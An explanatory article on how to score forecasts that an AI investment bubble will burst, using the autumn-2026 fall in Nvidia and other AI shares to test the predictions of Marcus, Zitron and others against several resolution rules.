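# Judging forecasts of an AI investment bubble: the diagnosis, the date and how to score them

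## What a bubble forecast claims, and what happened to AI shares in 2026

An investment bubble is a period in which prices stand well above what the assets' later earnings can justify, though economists have proposed rival definitions. A forecast that a bubble will burst combines two claims, that prices are too high today and that they will collapse by a certain time. A forecaster can be right about the prices and wrong about the date, because an overpriced share may fall this month or in three years.

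Economists spent much of 2026 watching to see whether an AI bubble would burst, as Mathis noted in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026). From October, shares in companies that supply and finance AI fell steeply. The sell-off was still under way on Sunday 6 December 2026, so the latest prices are from Friday 4 December.

### The terms

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future earnings, and its earnings-based value is what those earnings are worth today. Money that arrives later counts for less, because investors could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. Let *E* with a subscript *t* stand for earnings per share in year *t*, all of which the company pays out, and *r* for the yearly return that investors demand. Then the value is

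$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{E_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

and if earnings grow for ever at a steady rate *g*, lower than *r*, the sum shrinks to

$$V=\frac{E_1}{r-g}$$

Suppose a company will earn $5 a share next year, investors demand an 8% return, and earnings will grow by 3% a year. The earnings-based value of a share is then 5/(0.08 − 0.03), or $100. If the share trades at $200, its price is twice what the earnings justify, and a whole market priced this way is a bubble. But someone who expects 5.5% growth calculates a value of 5/(0.08 − 0.055), or $200, and sees no bubble. The two views differ by 2.5 percentage points of future growth, which nobody can observe yet. If investors demand 9% instead of 8%, the $100 value falls to about $83, which is one reason news about interest rates moves share prices even when nothing about the business has changed.

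A drawdown is the percentage fall of a price from its earlier peak. If the $200 share drops to $120, the drawdown is 40%. Getting back to $200 then takes a rise of 67%, because the rise is measured from $120. Investors commonly call a fall of more than 10% from an index's recent high a correction, and a fall of 20% a bear market.

Short sellers try to profit from a fall in a share's price by borrowing a share, selling it, and later buying one to give back. Someone who sells at $200 and buys back at $120 keeps $80, less the cost of borrowing. But if the price first climbs to $300, the seller has a $100 loss on paper and the broker may demand more collateral. The seller may then have to close the position at a loss before the price falls, despite having predicted the fall correctly.

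The diagnosis is the claim that a bubble exists now, with the reasons for it, such as "AI shares cost twice what their earnings can support." The timing claim is a prediction of when the bubble will burst, such as "AI shares will halve in price before the end of 2027." Forecasters can also give a range of dates, or a probability for each year.

### From the boom to the October peak

In 2025 and 2026 technology companies spent heavily on data centers and the chips inside them. The revenue of Nvidia, the largest seller of those chips, is a rough gauge of how fast that spending grew. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). That puts the earlier quarter at about $57 billion.

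The buyers paid partly from their own profits and partly with money from lenders and new shareholders. By the third quarter of 2026, AI spending had turned cash flow negative at large companies including Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying Bloomberg. Nvidia also invested in other AI companies and gave financial guarantees, so it depended on their success in more than one way.

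Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October 2026 that stood for the next two months. On 26 October, Mathis was still describing a possible soft landing. Investors were "pulling back funding", according to an Axios article that Mathis quoted, and the Australian data center company Firmus had retreated from a planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. One economist spoke of a "reassessment under way", and Axios of a "rational exuberance phase".

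### The fall, the rebound and the second fall

The worst stretch came in mid-November. On 17 November Nvidia reported results that beat expectations, including analysts' forecast of about $109 billion in revenue. Its shares rose after hours but lost the gain the next day. On 19 November Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public at $83 a share in the biggest IPO ever. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reported that AI shares fell that day on worries that their boom might be over.

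Nvidia's shares fell 14% on Friday 20 November. They closed 47.5% below their 6 October level, as Bomey reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026), and the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value. Over the same period the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 11.6%. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers the shares on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, fell 17.9%. Anthropic's shares touched $115.10 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.91 on their second.

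Nvidia shares fell as low as $124.50 that Friday, their lowest price since mid-May 2025, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026), an Austrian agency report. So at that price, anyone who had shorted Nvidia in the summer of 2025 and held the position through the climb to the October record was ahead, before borrowing costs.

On Monday 23 November Nvidia announced the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned earlier in the month. The shares, which had fallen to 52.5% of their peak, rose 31% in a day but were still about 31% below the peak. They fell again on Tuesday and closed at $149.30 on Wednesday.

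That Wednesday, 25 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell as much as 4.7% during trading, to 20% below its October record. The decline from that record had wiped out more than $8.5 trillion of value. Nvidia accounted for about 23% of the decline, and together with Micron, Intel, AMD, Lam Research and Applied Materials for more than 60%. News outlets ran headlines saying a bear market was near. By the close, the index had recovered to 26,046.90, down only 0.64% on the day. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) gives the October peak as 31,361, so the index closed about 17% below it and was down 20% only during trading. The index had also been more than 20% below that peak during trading on the previous Friday, when its low was 24,910.

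A bear market at that point would have been the index's first since the sell-off over tariffs in April 2025. Suppose someone had said in June 2025 that AI shares were a bubble and that the Nasdaq 100 would lose a fifth of its value within a year. Those twelve months passed without such a fall, and the index later reached a record.

The rebound continued through a shortened Friday session after Thanksgiving, completing Wall Street's strongest week in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). But it recovered only part of the loss. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. On 30 November the Nasdaq 100 closed at 27,065.43, about 14% below its peak but about 7% up for the year.

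AI shares fell again on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.81%, AMD 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), and the software company Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Most of the market did not fall as sharply. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen with an hour of trading left. Anthropic also fared better than Nvidia, briefly trading at its highest level since its debut before slipping to a small loss, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

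Closing levels for the two broad indexes show how much of the fall remained. The final levels come from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), among others. The closes for 20 November were calculated from the weekly changes in the ABC News table, and the differences from 6 October from Bomey's percentages.

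| Close on | S&P 500 | Below 6 October | Nasdaq Composite | Below 6 October | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | 7,323.63 | 6% | 24,429.89 | 11% | Xinhua |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 12% | 22,617.73 | 18% | Bomey, ABC News |
| 25 November | 7,182.78 | 8% | 23,585.80 | 14% | ABC News |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 7% | 24,129.50 | 12% | The Korea Times |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 7% | 24,186.78 | 12% | Xinhua |

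On 4 December, both indexes were almost exactly where they had been a week earlier, and well above their November lows. Nvidia's shares had done worse. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) put them almost 45% below their record, but that figure is rough because the article appeared after the close, while the price was still falling in late trading.

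### The businesses behind the shares

Nvidia's share price nearly halved within weeks of a quarter in which its revenue had doubled. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, while analysts expected $125 billion. The fall therefore did not begin with a drop in Nvidia's reported sales. But strong sales don't refute a bubble diagnosis, which concerns earnings over many years. A chipmaker's sales can stay high for as long as its customers can find the money.

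Those customers' own customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known developers of AI models. A market strategist quoted by Bomey said that Anthropic's IPO priced at a record valuation. Such a price reflects the earnings buyers expect from a company, rather than its current earnings.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter, according to media reports summarized by Xinhua. The news caused Tokyo shares of SoftBank, an early backer of OpenAI, to go from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within one day.

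### The causes that news reports gave

Journalists and market analysts offered many explanations for the sell-off, often several in the same article:

- Investors doubted that AI would produce enough profit and productivity to pay for the chips and data centers. The negative cash flows at the big technology companies fed this doubt in the autumn, and OpenAI's missed target added to it in December.
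- Credit tightened. Lenders and shareholders grew choosier about which AI projects to fund, at a time when companies were borrowing heavily to build.
- Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November into Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based AI cloud provider. Huang resigned, returned after 11 days, and testified before a Senate committee on 3 December.
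- Reuters reported on 20 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. On 4 December the company missed the deadline for its quarterly report because of problems with its internal financial controls, as Combs reported in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (2026).
- Politicians of both parties pressed for closer scrutiny of chip exports, which could reduce sales at Nvidia and AMD.
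- In the November midterm elections voters backed moratoriums on data centers, and several candidates who opposed new ones won. Investors also expected tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' victory.
- Inflation rose, and traders came to expect the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise its main interest rate in December from a range of 3.75% to 4%. Betz (2026), in *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises*, added new tariff proposals to the pressures of 25 November.
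- Anthropic's IPO disappointed investors who had hoped that it would draw buyers back to AI shares. The stock first dropped below its $83 offer price on 24 November, three trading days after its debut.

Some of these bear on what AI companies will earn in the long run. Others concern one company's management, or would have pushed down share prices in any industry. A forecaster who named one of them in advance has a better claim to have understood the fall than one who said only that prices would drop.

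### What was undecided on 6 December

Nvidia had not yet filed its quarterly report, which CNBC expected by Wednesday 9 December. The company said the weaknesses in its controls had not caused any misstatement in its earlier accounts, but warned that they could cause one in future. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, thought the delay would be immaterial if Nvidia only needed to add disclosures after Huang's testimony. Luria thought a restatement of past results would worry investors more, because it could also change the outlook. The board's inquiry was continuing, and S&P Global Ratings was considering downgrading Nvidia's credit rating.

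The Federal Reserve was to meet on 8 and 9 December. Futures prices implied a roughly 95% chance of a quarter-point rate rise, so a rise alone would surprise few people. A weak jobs report on 4 December had already led traders to expect fewer rises in 2027, as The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported. OpenAI had most of December left to approach its fourth-quarter target and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027.

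Prices did not yet show whether a bubble was bursting. If the October records stand and the decline resumes, 6 October will look like the day the bubble began to burst. If the indexes recover the remaining 7% and 12%, the autumn of 2026 may be remembered as a correction that hit Nvidia hardest. A forecast of a collapse by the end of 2026 still had 18 trading days to come true.

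## Splitting a forecast into claims that can be checked

Most published bubble forecasts contain more than a diagnosis and a date. Suppose an analyst writes: "AI shares cost twice what their earnings can support, because the companies that buy the chips lose money on them. Lenders will run out of patience, and the shares will probably halve before the end of 2027." A judge can take seven items from those two sentences:

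- the diagnosis: AI shares cost twice what they should
- the reasons: chip buyers lose money
- the mechanism, meaning whatever will bring prices down: lenders stop lending
- the event: AI share prices fall
- the size: by half
- the date: before the end of 2027
- the confidence: "probably", so more than 50%

Real forecasts leave out some of these items, and the judge should then leave them blank rather than guess what the forecaster meant. If a forecast didn't say how far shares would fall, the forecaster can't later take credit for predicting a halving, and a critic can't object that they fell by only 15%.

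Reasons and mechanism need separate entries because what ends a boom can have little to do with why prices were too high. In November 2026 the investigation of Nvidia's chief executive helped push down AI shares, which nobody could have predicted from an argument about AI companies' profits.

These four forecasts range from the most exact to one with no date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT), predicted a collapse within weeks in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (2024). Ed Zitron, a technology writer, listed the conditions for a burst in *AI Bubble 2027* (2025). A commenter on a web forum gave a probability for the next five years. According to Harvey's *One Analyst Says AI Is the Biggest Bubble in History* (2025), the British analyst Julien Garran diagnosed a record bubble but could not say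 when it would peak.

| Forecast | Event | Size | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, August 2024 | Financial collapse of the generative AI bubble | None | "Days or weeks"; also before the end of 2024 | Flat statement for the first, "likely" for the second |
| Zitron, August 2025 | Big technology companies pull back, funding dries up and AI companies die | None | The next 18 months, or about February 2027 | "Could" |
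| Forum comment, about 2024 | AI investment falls and AI shares crash, both for at least three months | "Large" fall in investment | Within five years | 80% or more |
| Garran, October 2025 | The bubble pops | None | None | None |

### Finding the right words and their date

Phrases such as "soon" and "the next 18 months" count from the day the forecaster wrote them, so a judge should look for the earliest dated text. Relying on copies and summaries leads to mistakes. Mind Matters (2024), a news and commentary site, quoted Marcus's "days or weeks" post and dated it 3 August 2024. It also quoted a different post of his from 9 November, about diminishing returns in language models, which warned that the bubble "may burst quickly" once everyone realized that competition would keep profits low. A judge who confused the two posts would move the deadline for "days or weeks" from autumn 2024 to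 around the new year.

The headline over the November quotation described the bubble as near bursting, which is stronger than Marcus's conditional "may". Harvey's article is headlined "17x Worse Than Dot-Com", but in it Garran estimates that the AI bubble is 17 times larger, and a larger bubble does not necessarily do more damage. Editors write most headlines, so a judge should not hold forecasters to them, except in personal newsletters, where authors normally choose their own.

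Many headlines are questions. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* His answer was "Hard to say, but definitely not out of the question." Neither the question nor the answer could turn out to be false.

A statement that a bubble "may" burst stays true whether or not it bursts, so it should count as neither a hit nor a miss. "Likely" at least means a probability above 50%. "Imminent" rules out a wait of several years but sets no deadline, so the judge has to look for one elsewhere in the text. If there isn't one, the date is too vague to check, and choosing a deadline afterwards would let the judge choose the verdict.

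Forecasters also reword their claims over time, so a reviewer should list every version by date and check each against its own deadline. A firm claim from 2024 still counts even if the forecaster softened it in 2025.

### A collapse in "days or weeks"

Marcus's August 2024 post contains three dates for the bubble's collapse. He had just sent WIRED an essay predicting it for 2025. In the post he dropped that date as too late and wrote that the collapse was "days or weeks from now, not months". A few paragraphs later he called it imminent, "likely before the end of the calendar year".

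The last two dates differ in confidence as well as length. Let *T* be the day of the collapse, and read "weeks" generously as the eight weeks to the end of September. Any collapse by then is also a collapse by the end of the year, so

$$P(T\le 30\text{ September})\le P(T\le 31\text{ December})$$

If "likely" meant 70%, Marcus could not consistently put the chance of a collapse within weeks above 70%, yet he stated it as a fact. A judge should record both claims as he worded them. Recording only the collapse within weeks would make Marcus look more certain than the whole post supports, but omitting it would hide the post's boldest claim.

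Marcus was less definite about what the collapse would involve than about when it would come. Investors "may well stop forking out money", he wrote, and companies worth billions "may fold". But he said outright that he meant a financial collapse, which is specific enough to check. No such collapse happened in 2024. Marcus himself wrote after the release of GPT-5 that enthusiasm had kept rising until recently.

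The missed dates don't show that his reasons were wrong, and each reason needs its own test. He argued that generative AI did not work very well and that some companies were valued at a couple of hundred times their earnings. In the November post he added that AI companies were all building much the same product and would be forced into price wars.

Some of his other statements about the end of the bubble are much firmer than others. In an August 2023 essay, which Communications of the ACM also published, Marcus wrote that the bubble "could easily burst" if nobody solved the problem of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. On 28 July 2024, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, he wrote that generative AI would "soon flame out". Within days, Marcus (2024) published an obituary for the bubble: "November, 2022 - July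 2024, RIP". Within about a week, he had declared the bubble dead and then predicted that it would collapse in days or weeks.

In *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, published in March 2025, Marcus wrote that deflation "may have already started" and noted that Nvidia's shares were down 17.75% for the year. That August he told Fortune, "We are off the cliff", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’*. The remark implies that a crash is inevitable but doesn't say when it will come. In the same interview Marcus called himself "someone who foresaw the problems and was correct about them". That claim is about his diagnosis, and a judge should not treat it as evidence that his dates were right.

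Marcus again announced the end of the bubble during the sell-off of autumn 2026. On 13 November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) traced his warnings back to August 2023, when he had suggested that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. Three days later, *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) said the bubble looked to have "finally popped". In it, Marcus recalled calling the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025, and noted that Oracle's shares had fallen around 61% since. He did not mention the dates he gave in August 2024.

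The Oracle call should be recorded separately. It was well timed for Oracle but about a year early for Nvidia, whose shares peaked in October 2026, so it succeeds as a forecast about Oracle but not as one about AI shares in general. The narrower reading is fairer because Marcus tied the call to one deal, but a forecast that narrow gives little indication of when the whole bubble would burst.

He gave two main reasons in November 2026 for thinking the end had come. The first was that AI companies still had no technical advantage that would protect their profits, which he had argued since 2023. The second was that Nvidia, which had financed many of its own customers, was expected to rein in such deals under its interim chief executive. Jensen Huang's return to the job a week later weakened the second reason but not the first.

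### Conditions in place of a date

Zitron opened *AI Bubble 2027* by saying that he was hesitant to give direct timelines and would not write a strict one. The title parodies *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI, so it should not count as a date. But the text does give two rough dates. Zitron wrote about what "could happen in the next 18 months", and estimated that things would "have truly collapsed" around February 2027.

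The February date came from an estimate by Jon Sakoda, a venture capitalist, that the industry would run out of money in six quarters if venture capital firms kept investing at the same pace. Zitron counted six quarters forward from August 2025. Sakoda's claim was about money available for investment, and Zitron inferred the collapse from it. The forecast is therefore fairly recorded as an approximate date of February 2027 with no probability attached. On 6 December 2026, that date had not yet arrived.

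Zitron defined the burst more exactly, as a series of events in which big technology companies retreat from AI, investment dries up, and AI companies fail because they can't raise money, go public or find a buyer. The definition does not include share prices. The conditions below come from the free part of his post, with their status on 6 December 2026.

| Condition | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
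| Nvidia's growth slows | Open | Nvidia's revenue was still doubling from year to year |
| AI funding starts drying up | Too vague | Zitron named no amount; lenders grew choosier in autumn 2026, but Anthropic still went public |
| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses | Open | Both were still in business |
| Going public is "nigh-on impossible" for both | Failed for Anthropic, open for OpenAI | Anthropic listed in November; OpenAI had not yet tried |
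| Meta, Google, Amazon or Microsoft ends its spending spree, partly because it has built enough | Open | Heavy spending continued in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Markets make big technology companies prove their AI revenue | Too vague | Almost any sell-off over AI profits would fit |
| AI startups start dying | Too vague | Some startups fail every year |
| CoreWeave, a data center company, dies | Open | A bankruptcy would settle it; journalists named none among the causes of the sell-off |
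| OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, fails to get off the ground, or OpenAI can't pay for it | Too vague | Zitron set no deadline and expected trouble even if the expansion went ahead |

Zitron hedged the claim about going public by adding that even a successful listing would expose the companies' "rotten economics". Anthropic's IPO refuted the original claim. The added claim can't be tested because Zitron did not say what would count as exposure, and a judge should still score the original claim as wrong.

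He also made a slowdown in Nvidia's growth part of his account of how the bubble would burst. Once that growth slowed, he wrote, "the AI story crumbles with it". In autumn 2026 investors lost confidence before it had slowed. Elsewhere in the post, Zitron had allowed for a less specific cause, calling the bubble "driven by vibes not returns" and expecting its end to be an emotional reaction.

Some of the conditions are necessary. "For the bubble to burst, one of these companies has to die," Zitron wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. The burst can then be no more likely than that death. Someone who sees a 40% chance that at least one of them dies by February 2027 can't put the chance of a burst by then above 40%, however likely the other conditions are. Adding necessary conditions makes a forecast more detailed and less likely to come true, though readers may find the detailed version more convincing.

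Zitron's later judgement fits this definition. On 20 November 2026, he wrote in *Premium* that the bubble "is yet to burst" but that the burst was clearly on the way (Zitron, 2026). Four days earlier, Marcus had said it had popped. Both think AI is a bubble, but Marcus was looking largely at falling shares and Nvidia's retreat from financing, while Zitron had two companies in mind, and both were still in business.

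### Zitron's firmer dates and changing reasons

Zitron has been more definite elsewhere. Asked to guess when the bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026", according to the programmer Dan Luu's list of his predictions, quoted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). That quarter ended on 30 June, more than three months before Nvidia's record. The prediction had a clear deadline and failed, but it deserves less weight than a date he volunteered, because he was asked to guess.

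Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* also quoted Zitron's explanation for moving away from dates. Zitron said he had realized that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and preferred to set out the conditions under which the bubble would pop, but he stood by his prediction. Luu suspected that earlier misses had prompted the change. A forecaster who stands by a date has not withdrawn it, so the date belongs in the record with the conditions.

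Luu's check also shows how easily a judge can extract the wrong claim. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI did not collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu reread the post and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction came true. But Luu left the claim out because it was close to a tautology, since a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. Counting many such claims as successes would make almost anyone's record look good.

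Luu had ChatGPT list predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read the posts behind them. One clear miss was about Cursor, an AI coding tool. Zitron expected it to sell at a fire-sale price and thought even $10 billion was implausible. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. The claim is easy to score because it specified an event and a number.

Confidence is harder to extract, because Zitron rarely gives percentages. When Google forecast 500 million users for its Gemini assistant, he called the number so unrealistic that someone should have been fired over it. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu would translate some of Zitron's strongest statements into a probability of 99.9999% or more. A more lenient judge could treat them as insults that don't express an exact probability. This choice greatly affects any numerical score, so the judge should record the original wording next to the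 percentage.

Zitron's reasons have changed too, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). In 2024 he argued that businesses hardly used AI and that the models had peaked or were about to. By April 2026 businesses were paying for AI on a large scale, the models had improved and the cost of using them had fallen sharply, and Zitron relied much more on accusations of fraud. He may have had good grounds for changing his argument, but each reason needs a date, because a bust caused by false accounting would support what he wrote in 2026 but not what he wrote in 2024.

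Zitron judges his own record more favorably. In *AI Bubble 2027*, he wrote that many of his earlier warning signs, which he calls pale horses, had already come true. One was that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage, which anyone can verify. Another was "discord in AI investment", which is so vague that it would be hard to show it was absent in any year.

### A five-year probability, and no date at all

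The forum commenter saw an 80% or greater chance of a bust within five years, arguing that the industry could not keep investing more than $600 billion a year for relatively little revenue and no profit at the leading AI developers. The comment appears to date from 2024, because the same discussion refers to OpenAI's Strawberry project, released as a model that September, as still to come. If so, the five-year window closes in 2029.

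This forecast has an explicit probability and an end date, but the commenter claimed no particular edge in judging when the bubble would burst. These are compatible, because someone can be fairly sure that a bust will come within five years and have no idea which year it will be. The commenter later raised the probability from 80% to 90% and then returned to 80%, so the record needs all three entries. Keeping only the latest would hide the change of mind, and keeping only the 90% would overstate the commenter's confidence.

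For the event to occur, AI investment must fall by a large amount, AI shares must crash, and both must stay down for at least three months. Events in autumn 2026 had not met those terms by 6 December. Even counting from Nvidia's peak on 6 October, three months would not end until 6 January 2027, and Nvidia's sales did not yet indicate a large fall in investment. "Large" and "crash" remain undefined, so people could still disagree about whether a 25% fall that lasted until spring would count.

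Garran's diagnosis is the most sweeping of the four. Harvey quotes him as calling AI "the biggest and most dangerous bubble the world has ever seen", four times as big as the American housing bubble that ended in 2008. These comparisons don't predict the size of the fall. Harvey's article is a two-minute summary, so anyone judging the forecast should take the exact wording from Garran's own research.

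Garran's reasons included a rise of nearly $1 trillion in a year in the value of ten AI startups without profits, and losses at almost every company in the industry except Nvidia. The mechanism he described was a shortage of money. He said high valuations were drying up venture capital for AI startups, leaving a shrinking group of very large investors such as SoftBank, foreign governments and Nvidia itself.

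Garran's claim that nobody will ever build a commercially successful app on a large language model can be tested at any time, because a single example would refute it. ChatGPT looks like a counterexample if success means sales, but a judge who takes it to mean profit would need OpenAI's accounts.

Garran's forecast of a burst is harder to refute. He saw two ways he might be wrong: the bubble could last longer than expected and waste more capital, or somebody could build superintelligence. He thought the first more likely. A long delay would therefore fit what he said, and without a date or a maximum wait, no number of further record highs could prove him wrong about the burst.

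## Deciding what counts as the bubble bursting

Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron disagreed in November 2026 about whether the AI bubble had burst, largely because they meant different things by "burst". Forecasters can prevent such disputes by publishing resolution criteria, rules written in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true.

Betting and forecasting sites need such rules because they have to pay or score participants. Four sets of rules for an AI crash had deadlines in late 2026, and the same sell-off could count as a crash under some of them but not others.

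### What to measure, and for how long

Share prices are the easiest thing to measure, since exchanges publish them every trading day. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the simplest rule based on them, under which the bubble has popped if shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google drop by a certain percentage for a certain time.

Such a rule also needs a starting price. On 2 December 2026, the PHLX Semiconductor index of chip companies was still 35.9% above its level at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, a similar chip index had been 43% below its June record (Phillips, *SOXL Crashes 32% in Its Third-Worst Day Ever*, 2026).

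The required length of the fall can matter as much as its size. Nvidia closed 39% below its record on Thursday 19 November, 47.5% below it on Friday and about 31% below it on Monday. Under a rule that requires one close at least 40% below the record, Nvidia's bubble burst that Friday, but it did not burst that week if the rule requires two such closes in a row.

Some rules also require the fall to be fast. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the market *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* requires a fund of seven large technology stocks to lose 35% within ten trading days. Its creator wanted to capture a quick and large decrease, but a commenter objected that prices could halve slightly too slowly to trigger the rule. The commenter proposed a 40% fall from any peak, with less than half of the loss recovered within a year. That version is closer to what most people mean by a burst,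 but nobody could confirm one until a year after the fall.

The creator originally set the threshold at 20%, then raised it to 35% after a commenter called 20% "nothing". By then one other person had already bet. The stricter rule may have been better, but the change meant that early and late bets were on different events.

Prices also react to interest rates and tariffs, so some people prefer to measure the AI business itself. Revenue does this more directly than prices but changes more slowly. Many bubble forecasters have startup funding in mind, but one huge deal can distort the total. Bankruptcies are easy to recognize, but they tend to come late and can also result from fraud.

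Another option is to rely on human judgment, which can take account of things that a price threshold misses. The forum essay suggests waiting until five publications, including the Financial Times and The Economist, all say that an AI bubble has popped, or until at least 90% of financial experts in a credible survey agree that it has. But if all five publications must agree, one cautious editor could delay the verdict for months.

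### Four definitions

Polymarket is a site where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Its contract, Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, opened on 19 November 2025. It pays out on an "industry downturn" by 31 December 2026, which means at least three of these six events:

| Event | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia closes 50% below its all-time high | No; the lowest close was 47.5% below |
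| The semiconductor fund SOXX closes 40% below its all-time high | Very probably yes, on 20 November |
| OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy | No |
| Another company acquires OpenAI | No |
| The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at $1.00 or lower for five days in a row on the SiliconData index | Probably not |
| TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its all-time high | True of Super Micro when the contract opened |

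The SOXX entry is inferred from the 43% fall Phillips reported in the index behind SOXL, a fund that triples the index's daily moves. SOXX has tracked the same index in recent years, so it should have fallen by nearly the same amount. The H100 entry is also uncertain, but a collapse in rental prices would be surprising while Nvidia's sales were still doubling.

The second definition comes from Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, which can resolve Yes in two ways. One is a "sustained" fall of at least 20% from peak valuations in Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla "during any consecutive 3-month period in 2026". The other is a fall of at least 15% in the Nasdaq 100 over such a period, provided that major financial media explicitly attribute it to an "AI bubble burst" or something similar. The media named in the rules are Bloomberg, Reuters, CNBC and The Wall Street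 Journal. A crash with an unrelated cause, such as a war or a monetary shock, counts as No unless the media explicitly tie it to fears of an AI bubble.

A user of a forecasting site run by RAND, an American research institute, proposed the third. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) defines a burst as a decline of 30% or more in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." The midterms are in November 2026, but the question's listed closing date is 4 November 2025. The proposer added that a burst might take 6 to 12 months to become clear but would then be unmistakable. A correct Yes forecast therefore might not have been recognizable as correct at the deadline.

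The fourth is a private bet, which Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced in 2025. Ellen pays Abramovitch $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch pays Ellen $25,000 if there is one. A crash means at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
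- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the fourth quarter of 2026.

### The autumn sell-off under each definition

Nvidia's highest close was $239.24 on 6 October, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). The drawdowns below are measured from that price for Nvidia and from the October peak of 31,361 for the Nasdaq 100.

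| Definition | Figures that matter | Verdict on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 20 November: Nvidia down 47.5%, chip index down 43% | Not yet; probably one event short |
| Manifold | 25 November: Nasdaq 100 down 17% | The fall was large enough; the answer depends on the press |
| RAND question | 30 October: Nvidia down 14.5%; 13 November: down 32% | No; the fall came too late |
| Ellen–Abramovitch bet | Nvidia's revenue $115.8 billion in a quarter; OpenAI's about $50 billion annualized | No, with no realistic chance of a Yes |

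The RAND question shows how much a deadline can matter. On 30 October, the last trading day before the week of the midterms, Nvidia closed 14.5% below its record, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). On 13 November, ten days after the election, the shares were 32% below the record. Anthropic, the other company named in the question, had no publicly traded shares until 19 November.

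But the RAND question could also have resolved as Yes long before the autumn, because it set no starting price. In early April 2025, less than a month after the question's start date, the tariff sell-off left Nvidia about 37% below its January record. A literal reader could have declared the bubble burst then, although the shares later rose to about two and a half times that low. A less literal reader could have cited the word "etc." as a reason to refuse.

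The Manifold market's first route has a similar gap. "Sustained" could mean that the seven stocks must stay 20% down for three months, or only that they must fall that far at some point within three months. On the first reading, the autumn sell-off could hardly count, because three months from the early October peak would end in January 2027, after the market's deadline.

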